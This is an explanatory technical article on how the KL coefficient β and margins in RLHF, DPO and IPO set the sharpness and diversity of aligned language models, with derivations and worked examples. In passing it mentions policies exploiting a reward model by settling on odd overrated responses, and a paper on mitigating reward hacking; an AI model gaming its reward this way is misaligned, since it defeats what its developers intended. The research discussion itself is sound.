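# The temperature parameter in preference training: how the KL coefficient and margins set the confidence and variety of aligned language models

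## How a language model comes to prefer some answers over others

The KL coefficient, written β, is a number that developers choose when they train a language model on human preferences. It sets how heavily training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. It also helps determine how strongly the trained model favours an answer over one rated slightly lower, which is why researchers also call it a temperature. Models usually give more confident and less varied answers after preference training than before it, and β is one suspected cause.

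### Language models as probability distributions

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a response, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Researchers who train models by reward call this distribution the policy and write it π.

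Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The sky this morning is", and only three words are possible. The model gives "blue" a probability of 60%, "grey" 30% and "green" 10%. A user who runs the prompt many times will see "blue" about six times in ten.

The user can change these proportions without retraining the model by adjusting the sampling temperature *t*. The model first produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Sampling at temperature *t* means dividing every score by *t* before this conversion. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes an equivalent method, which raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and then rescales the results to add up to one.

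| Next word | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 1 (unchanged) | *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| grey | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| green | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

At *t* = 0.5 the recipe squares each probability, so "blue" goes from twice as likely as "grey" to four times as likely. At *t* = 0 the software always picks the most probable word, and at very high temperatures the probability of each of the three words approaches one third. The words keep the same order of probability at every positive temperature. Lower temperatures tend to give better but less varied text, according to the work reviewed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019).

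The last row of the table gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. For three words, it is highest when all three are equally likely, at the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of options, meaning the number of equally likely words that would have the same entropy. It is 2.5 for the unchanged model and 1.8 for the model at *t* = 0.5.

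Sampling temperature acts after training is over, on one token at a time. β acts during training, through scores for whole responses.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of both his terms and stopped.

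The further training has three standard steps, a pattern OpenAI set with InstructGPT in 2022. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples. Next, people mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the language model writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring responses. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

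Later recipes add to these steps or replace some of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct, instead of a model of human preferences. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, went through SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Because a finished model has usually passed through several stages, comparing it with its base model cannot show which stage made its answers more uniform.

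### From comparisons to rewards

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark out of ten. Training by reward nevertheless needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*) and that people's choices reflect the scores imperfectly:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

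Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. The gap can also be calculated from raters' choices. If six raters in ten prefer the first response, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4, and if nine in ten prefer it, the gap is about 2.2.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so a single score has no absolute meaning.

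The reward model also reduces many considerations to one number. Zhao imagines two answers to a medical question, one cautious and the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. A rater prefers the cautious answer. The label does not record how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. Labels also reflect fatigue, unclear instructions and real disagreement about values, and the reward model has to fit all of these with the same score.

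### The objective and its penalty

A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people compared. If training maximized the reward alone, the policy could settle on a narrow set of odd responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, which is the model this stage of training starts from, usually one produced by SFT.

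The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the average, over outcomes drawn from *P*, of the logarithm of the ratio of *P*'s probability to *Q*'s. It is zero when the two are identical. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, even though it is sometimes called the "KL distance". In the table above, the divergence of the *t* = 0.5 column from the unchanged column is 0.09, and in the other direction it is 0.12.

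The full objective is to earn as much reward as possible, on average, minus β times the divergence of the policy from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses to the prompt *x*. To estimate the second, software samples a response from the policy and subtracts its log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. In the exact solution of the objective, β divides the reward just as *t* divides the logits.

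According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β during training to stay near it. Developers later moved to a small fixed value, such as the 0.05 used in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024). Many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty, as do the 2026 recipes for the agent models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In those models, the KL coefficient can account for a loss of variety during reinforcement learning only in the sense that developers have set it to zero.

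### Measuring confidence and variety

The loss of variety, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of response, is called mode collapse or diversity collapse. A model's confidence is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. If the sky is blue on 60% of mornings, grey on 30% and green on 10%, the unchanged model in the table is calibrated and the model at *t* = 0.5 is overconfident about "blue".

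Researchers measure the variety of a model's responses by sampling a set of them and comparing them with each other. Entropy would be the natural measure, but nobody can list every possible response and its probability, and entropy counts two paraphrases of one answer as separate outcomes. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and applied three measures.

The simplest measure counts distinct n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. A set of responses that keeps repeating the same phrases has few distinct n-grams for its length. This measure favours short responses, so Kirk and colleagues used a corrected version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD).

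Embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A separate model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is one minus the average similarity between pairs of responses, so a value of zero means the responses are all alike.

A third approach uses a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set scores higher when its members contradict each other more often and imply each other less often.

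Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure of variety based on one from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives its effective number of species. The Vendi score extends this to any set of items with a numerical similarity between each pair. The calculation arranges the similarities in a square table, divides them by the number of items and takes the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise how the items group together. Sixteen identical responses score 1, and sixteen with nothing in common score 16. Ninety blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares score about 1.4, since one kind dominates. The score also remains more sensitive than average pairwise distance as the number of kinds grows. Going from four to eight equally common and wholly different kinds doubles the Vendi score but raises the average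 distance between two random draws only from 0.75 to 0.875.

Any of these measures can describe variety among responses to one prompt or across prompts. Kirk and colleagues computed variety for one prompt from 16 responses to it, and variety across prompts from one response to each prompt. A model that opens every reply with the same sentence has little variety across prompts. In their experiments, RLHF substantially reduced variety for a single prompt compared with SFT. It reduced variety across prompts less, and only on some measures.

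A model's answers can vary in wording but have much the same meaning, so the choice of diversity measure can decide the result. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies to a given text, using different words each time but sometimes keeping the content similar. One text asked what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes. A set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a set with similar content included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Human judges could tell the two kinds of set apart, but counting distinct n-grams did not distinguish them. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also reports low agreement between measures of form and measures of content, and finds the content measures more reliable.

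N-gram and embedding measures diverge in the same way in trained models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of models with published checkpoints from every stage of training. On a story-writing task, the version trained to reason before answering had a higher EAD score than the base model (0.80 versus 0.23) but a lower embedding distance (0.20 versus 0.54). A researcher who counted only n-grams would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

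Variety can also come from poor quality, since a set of random sentences looks varied on every measure. Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, so a model that stops making them will score lower on variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct answers alone, on tasks where a program could check them.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the narrowing. The first is the training objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, standard RLHF and DPO amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data, because two versions of Olmo 3 trained with the same sequence of methods but different data lost their variety at different stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback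 loop during training that may also be responsible, in which rewarding successful answers makes them more probable, the model then explores fewer alternatives, and entropy falls further. Finally, the narrowing may be the intended result of alignment, since a person who asks for help usually wants the best available answer rather than a random draw from everything the model could write.

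## How the KL coefficient sets the sharpness of the trained model

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy, has an exact solution called the target distribution. In it, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Training would produce this policy if it maximised the objective perfectly. When β is small, even a modest difference in reward between two responses has a very large effect on their relative probability.

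### Deriving the target distribution

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses *y*:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward *r*(*y*) equals β times the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

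The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms under the fraction do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

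The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has a single maximum, at π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the objective's derivative to zero under the constraint that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a reward model scores three ways of finishing "The sky this morning is", giving "grey" 1.2, "blue" 1.0 and "green" 0. The reference policy assigns them probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% respectively.

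| | blue | grey | green | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.90 |
| β = 1 | 59.8% | 36.5% | 3.7% | 0.80 |
| β = 0.3 | 50.5% | 49.2% | 0.3% | 0.71 |
| β = 0.1 | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

With a very large β, the trained model is almost identical to the reference policy, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. Unlike sampling temperature, β can change which response is most probable. Here "grey" overtakes "blue" once β falls below about 0.29, because β divides the reward but not the reference probabilities.

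Lowering β can increase entropy before reducing it. Suppose the reference policy gives 99% to a poor response and 1% to one that scores a point higher. As β falls to 0.22, the two become about equally likely. Below that, the distribution narrows again around the better response. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

### The odds between two responses

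*Z* is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. It cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's, a fact on which DPO also relies. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds between two responses are therefore the log-odds under the reference plus the reward difference divided by β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two responses that are equally likely under the reference. With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as probable as the other. If the rewards are equal, the odds are the same as under the reference for any β.

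The Bradley-Terry model connects these odds to raters' preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer the other, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, dividing this gap by β and taking the exponential gives odds of 4<sup>1/β</sup>. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* uses this case to show how far the target policy can depart from the raters' split. At β = 1, the policy matches the raters and gives the majority's choice 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million to one, and the majority's choice appears 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, the odds are 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> to one.

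Weaker majorities grow in the same way:

| Raters who prefer the first response | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The formula extends to more than two responses if a single set of scores can describe people's choices among all of them. It then multiplies each response's reference probability by the share of people who like that response best, raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning* gives the example of a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four options equal probability and β = 0.1, the target probability of the minimum wage option is 99.996%. Researchers disagree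 about whether this arithmetic explains the mode collapse seen in real models.

### Reward scale

The solution depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a change to the reward model can alter the temperature even if the configured β stays the same. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response to another, but an overconfident reward model scores the pair as though 94% did. The gap between the two scores is then twice what it should be, and a β of 0.1 acts on that pair like a β of 0.05.

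Normalising rewards also changes the temperature. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first project to apply RLHF to language models, rescaled the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting model. Shifting the mean doesn't change the target, but dividing by the standard deviation does. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 3, a β of 0.1 after normalisation corresponds to 0.3 before it, and the 80–20 example gives 99% instead of 99.9999%. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this division as a change of temperature and calls the lack of principled criteria for choosing the temperature an important open problem.

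Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in RLVR, can change the reward's scale from one prompt to the next. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version, which *GLM-5* (2026) uses for its reasoning stage, also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 16 of 32 answers are correct, the division widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2. If only one is correct, the gap becomes nearly 6. With a fixed KL penalty, the reward then has almost three times as much weight relative to the penalty on the harder prompt.

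The problem is harder when the reward comes from another model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student on the changes that reinforcement learning made to a teacher. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the trained teacher minus its log-probability under the teacher's reference model. By the closed-form solution, this difference reflects the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, and there is no known way to convert either quantity into the student's units. No single KL coefficient can suit every teacher and student, so the method adjusts the student's coefficient during training.

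Some developers also reset the reference policy during training, replacing it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its own optimum, the next round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After *k* rounds the policy equals the one that a single round would produce with β/*k*, so five rounds at 0.1 amount to one round at 0.02. In experiments the equivalence held for the reward model's scores, but resets earned significantly more true reward than a lower β did. This suggests that the formula, which describes only the limit of the two procedures, omits some effect of how the policy changes during training.

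### Entropy and cross-entropy

The KL penalty combines two quantities. One is the policy's entropy, *H*(π). The other is the cross-entropy, *H*(π, π<sub>ref</sub>), which is the average of minus the log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's responses. It is high when the policy writes things that the reference finds improbable. The penalty can be written as

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) \;-\; \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

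| Policy for the sky example | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Each word equally likely | 1.10 | 1.34 | 0.24 |
| Always "blue" | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A policy that always answers "blue" has the lowest cross-entropy, because "blue" is the reference's most probable word. The cross-entropy term alone would therefore favour a single response, just as the reward does. Only the entropy term favours spreading probability over several responses.

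*Diverse Preference Learning* gives the two terms separate weights, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy. The target distribution becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

where ∝ means "proportional to". The reward's divisor is now α, so the temperature is really the weight on entropy. Standard RLHF sets α equal to β, which ties the sharpness of the policy to the strength of its attachment to the reference. Setting α to twice β takes the square root of every response's probability under the standard target and rescales the results. In the 80–20 example with β = 0.1, odds of a million to one fall to 1,024 to one. This is a sequence-level temperature of 2, since it acts on the probabilities of whole responses.

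### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the strength of the new evidence to get the posterior odds. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the target distribution has the same form. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. Reducing the policy's divergence from the target is then variational inference, a standard method of approximating a posterior.

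In the 80–20 example, the prior odds are one to one. With β = 1, the evidence favours the first response by four to one, so the posterior odds are also four to one. With β = 0.1, the evidence becomes 4<sup>10</sup> to one, as if ten independent pieces of evidence had each favoured the first response by four to one, even though the raters have supplied no more information. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore calls the solution a generalised Bayesian update, in which the reward supplies a "pseudo-likelihood" instead of a true probability of the evidence.

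Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why developers need the KL penalty. Without it, the objective is the policy's average reward. If a single response has the highest reward, the best policy gives that response every time, because any probability placed elsewhere lowers the average. Better exploration or a perfect reward model would not change this. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work that found less fluent and less varied text after reward training in translation, summarisation, dialogue and several other tasks.

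They concede that a deterministic policy may be acceptable when a user wants only the best translation or summary. But they argue that a full distribution lets people measure a model's uncertainty, and that combining several samples often gives a better result than the single most probable output.

The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a target distribution from training the model to match it. For example, a developer who wants a model never to swear could choose a target that gives responses with swearing zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. If the trained model behaves badly, either the target was wrong or training failed to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly in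 proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### How closely training approaches the target

Real training optimises approximations of the objective for a limited time, so the trained policy can fall short of the exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues measured this gap on a task where they knew the reward function exactly. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters to continue stories with positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier. To estimate the reward of the exact solution, they drew many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After training on two million continuations, the policy earned clearly less reward than the exact solution at the same KL divergence, but longer training largely closed the gap.

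They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, whereas an exact solver would have reached the same distance each time. A policy may also stay near its starting point even without a KL penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, attribute this to developers rarely training models to convergence.

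Stopping training early can thus partly replace a KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. It cites evidence that a penalty raises the reward-model score at a given divergence but not the true reward. With a β of 0.01, further training would therefore keep pushing the model toward odds of 4<sup>100</sup> in favor of the majority's answer, but the finished model need not reach those odds.

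### Values in use

Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. For story continuations, they used a controller that adjusted β towards a target divergence of 10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. Each update changed β by at most 2%. With this approach, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the trained model, at least in the exact solution, because if the rewards doubled, the controller would double β.

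*Pixelis* (2026) still uses a controller of this kind, adjusting β between 0.001 and 100 to hold the divergence near 0.15 nats per token. The 2019 experiments used 24-token continuations, so their targets come to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. The *Pixelis* controller also responds to accumulated past error and to how quickly the error is changing, which helps it settle faster.

OpenAI compared several fixed coefficients for InstructGPT using human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best and that both 0 and 2 performed poorly. *Diverse Preference Learning* puts the usual range for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Two recipes with the same β can still differ in temperature if their reward scales differ.

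RLVR often uses a much smaller coefficient. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this value with GRPO in its comparison runs, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it with GRPO for grade-school mathematics. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by *e*<sup>1000</sup>. A penalty this small hardly restrains the preference for correct answers, but it can still affect how the policy divides its probability among them, since the exact solution keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as in the reference model.

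Developers weaken or drop the KL penalty for different reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed it from the reinforcement learning stage to allow freer updates, and reports that this did not destabilise training or lead to over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because its developers could not fit both the policy and the reference policy into the memory of their two graphics processors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty by subject, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The final version of TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses no penalty (β = 0). Lambert, one of its developers, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

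Removing the penalty works better in some settings than in others. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a recipe for agents that operate graphical interfaces, compared coefficients of 0.005 and zero in 7-billion-parameter models. Without the penalty, entropy fell sharply and scores on recorded tasks predicted success in live use less well. In *Target Policy Optimization*'s controlled tests, GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when rewards arrived only at the end of a task.

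Those controlled tests used a coefficient of 0.04, but they penalised divergence from a recent copy of the policy, which had generated the training responses. This penalty limits the size of each step but doesn't fix a final temperature. Each new copy becomes the starting point for the next step, so the sharpening accumulates, as it does with reference resets. Lambert describes a wider shift in 2026 agent recipes, from penalising distance from the original reference to limiting drift from the policy that generated the responses.

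Developers can also keep the penalty's entropy term and drop its cross-entropy term. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no KL penalty but adds an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001. The exact solution to such an objective doesn't depend on the reference policy, and it makes all correct answers with the same reward equally likely.

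Some of these recipes use the symbol β for something other than the KL coefficient. *GLM-5* lists β = 2 for its reasoning stage, where β is a bound for discarding tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* sets β to 0.1 for its own method and lists a separate KL coefficient of zero.

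With no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, the objective may have many solutions. If several answers are correct and earn the same reward, a policy that always gives one of them scores as well as one that gives each equally often. With even a tiny positive β, the best policy would be the one that keeps the correct answers in their reference proportions. When β is zero, the objective does not determine how varied the correct answers will be, so their variety depends on the starting model and the course of training.

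## How β and margins work inside direct preference losses

Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO cannot run with β at zero. It trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, and β multiplies the quantity that the policy learns from. With β at zero, every policy would have the same loss, so the model would learn nothing.

### Turning the target distribution into a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO by rearranging the formula for the target distribution. In RLHF, the formula takes a reward and gives the best policy. Solved for the reward, it takes a policy and gives the reward for which that policy would be best:

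$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z* cancels. Write *y<sub>w</sub>* for the preferred response and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the rejected one. The predicted probability that a rater prefers *y<sub>w</sub>* is then σ(β*m*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) and

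$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

This *m* is the log-ratio margin, which measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. DPO makes the labels in the data as probable as possible by minimising the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

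Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −95. After some training, the trained policy gives them −98 and −103. The first has risen by 2 and the second has fallen by 8, so the margin is 10 nats. With β = 0.1, the trained policy predicts that 73% of raters would prefer the first response.

If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest when β*m* = 1.39, the reward gap that fits an 80–20 split. Because the split fixes the product β*m*, a smaller β requires a larger margin. The margin is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 139 nats at β = 0.01. A margin of 13.9 nats multiplies the reference policy's odds by about a million, the same factor as in the RLHF target distribution.

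### What the gradient does

At each step, training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \nabla\big[\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the factor in front gives its strength. That factor includes σ(−β*m*), the probability that the policy still assigns to the wrong preference, which starts at one half and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

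| Strength of the push, βσ(−β*m*) | *m* = 0 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 | *m* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| β = 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

The initial gradient from a preference pair is ten times as large with β at 0.3 as with β at 0.03. By a margin of 20 nats, the gradient has almost vanished at 0.3, but at 0.03 it is still about 70% of its initial size. A large β therefore gives bigger first steps but a smaller final margin, which is why some papers describe it as aggressive and others as conservative.

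When raters disagree, the upward and downward pushes on the margin can balance. In the 80–20 case, eight labels in ten push the margin up and two push it down. At a margin of 13.9 nats, each upward push has a weight of 0.2 and each downward push a weight of 0.8, so the totals cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the sigmoid weight can make the model degenerate. Without it, pairs keep pushing at full strength however large the margin becomes.

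### Certain labels and the IPO loss

The balance disappears if every label for a pair favors the same response. The loss then keeps falling as β*m* grows, reaching zero only at an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this their main objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If people always prefer one response to another, the optimal policy gives the second zero probability, whatever the KL coefficient.

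Real preferences are seldom so uniform, but a small sample can make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time. In a dataset with a single label per pair, every preference looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less in practice because its reward model usually underfits such labels, which keeps the reward gap finite where the exact solution would make it infinite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

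Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. RLHF and DPO in effect reward the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. IPO rewards the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed one. With τ as the KL coefficient, the loss for a pair is, up to a constant factor,

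$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

IPO sets a target margin of 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1, and its loss pulls the policy back if it overshoots. If 80% of labels favour one response and 20% the other, the targets of +5 and −5 nats average to 3. When the reference model gives both responses equal probability, IPO then chooses the majority's answer about 95% of the time, against 99.9999% for DPO with the same coefficient, so the same coefficient corresponds to quite different temperatures in the two losses. Even if every label favours the same response, IPO chooses it 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 62% at τ = 1.

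Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy policy with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair, which together ranked all three. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always chose the top response at every τ they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the uniform reference when τ was large. Under DPO, the probability of a response that had never won a comparison also fell towards zero. These experiments isolate the behaviour of the loss and don't measure how far a language model moves in this direction before its developers stop training.

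In language models, IPO has not clearly outperformed DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tuned both methods on two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. IPO scored lower than DPO on all four in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges which of two answers to an instruction is better. With the Llama 3 base model, for example, IPO's length-corrected win rate was 14.4% and DPO's was 18.2%.

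A finite margin can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 5 nats. Length alone can create a difference that large, since every extra token lowers a response's log-probability.

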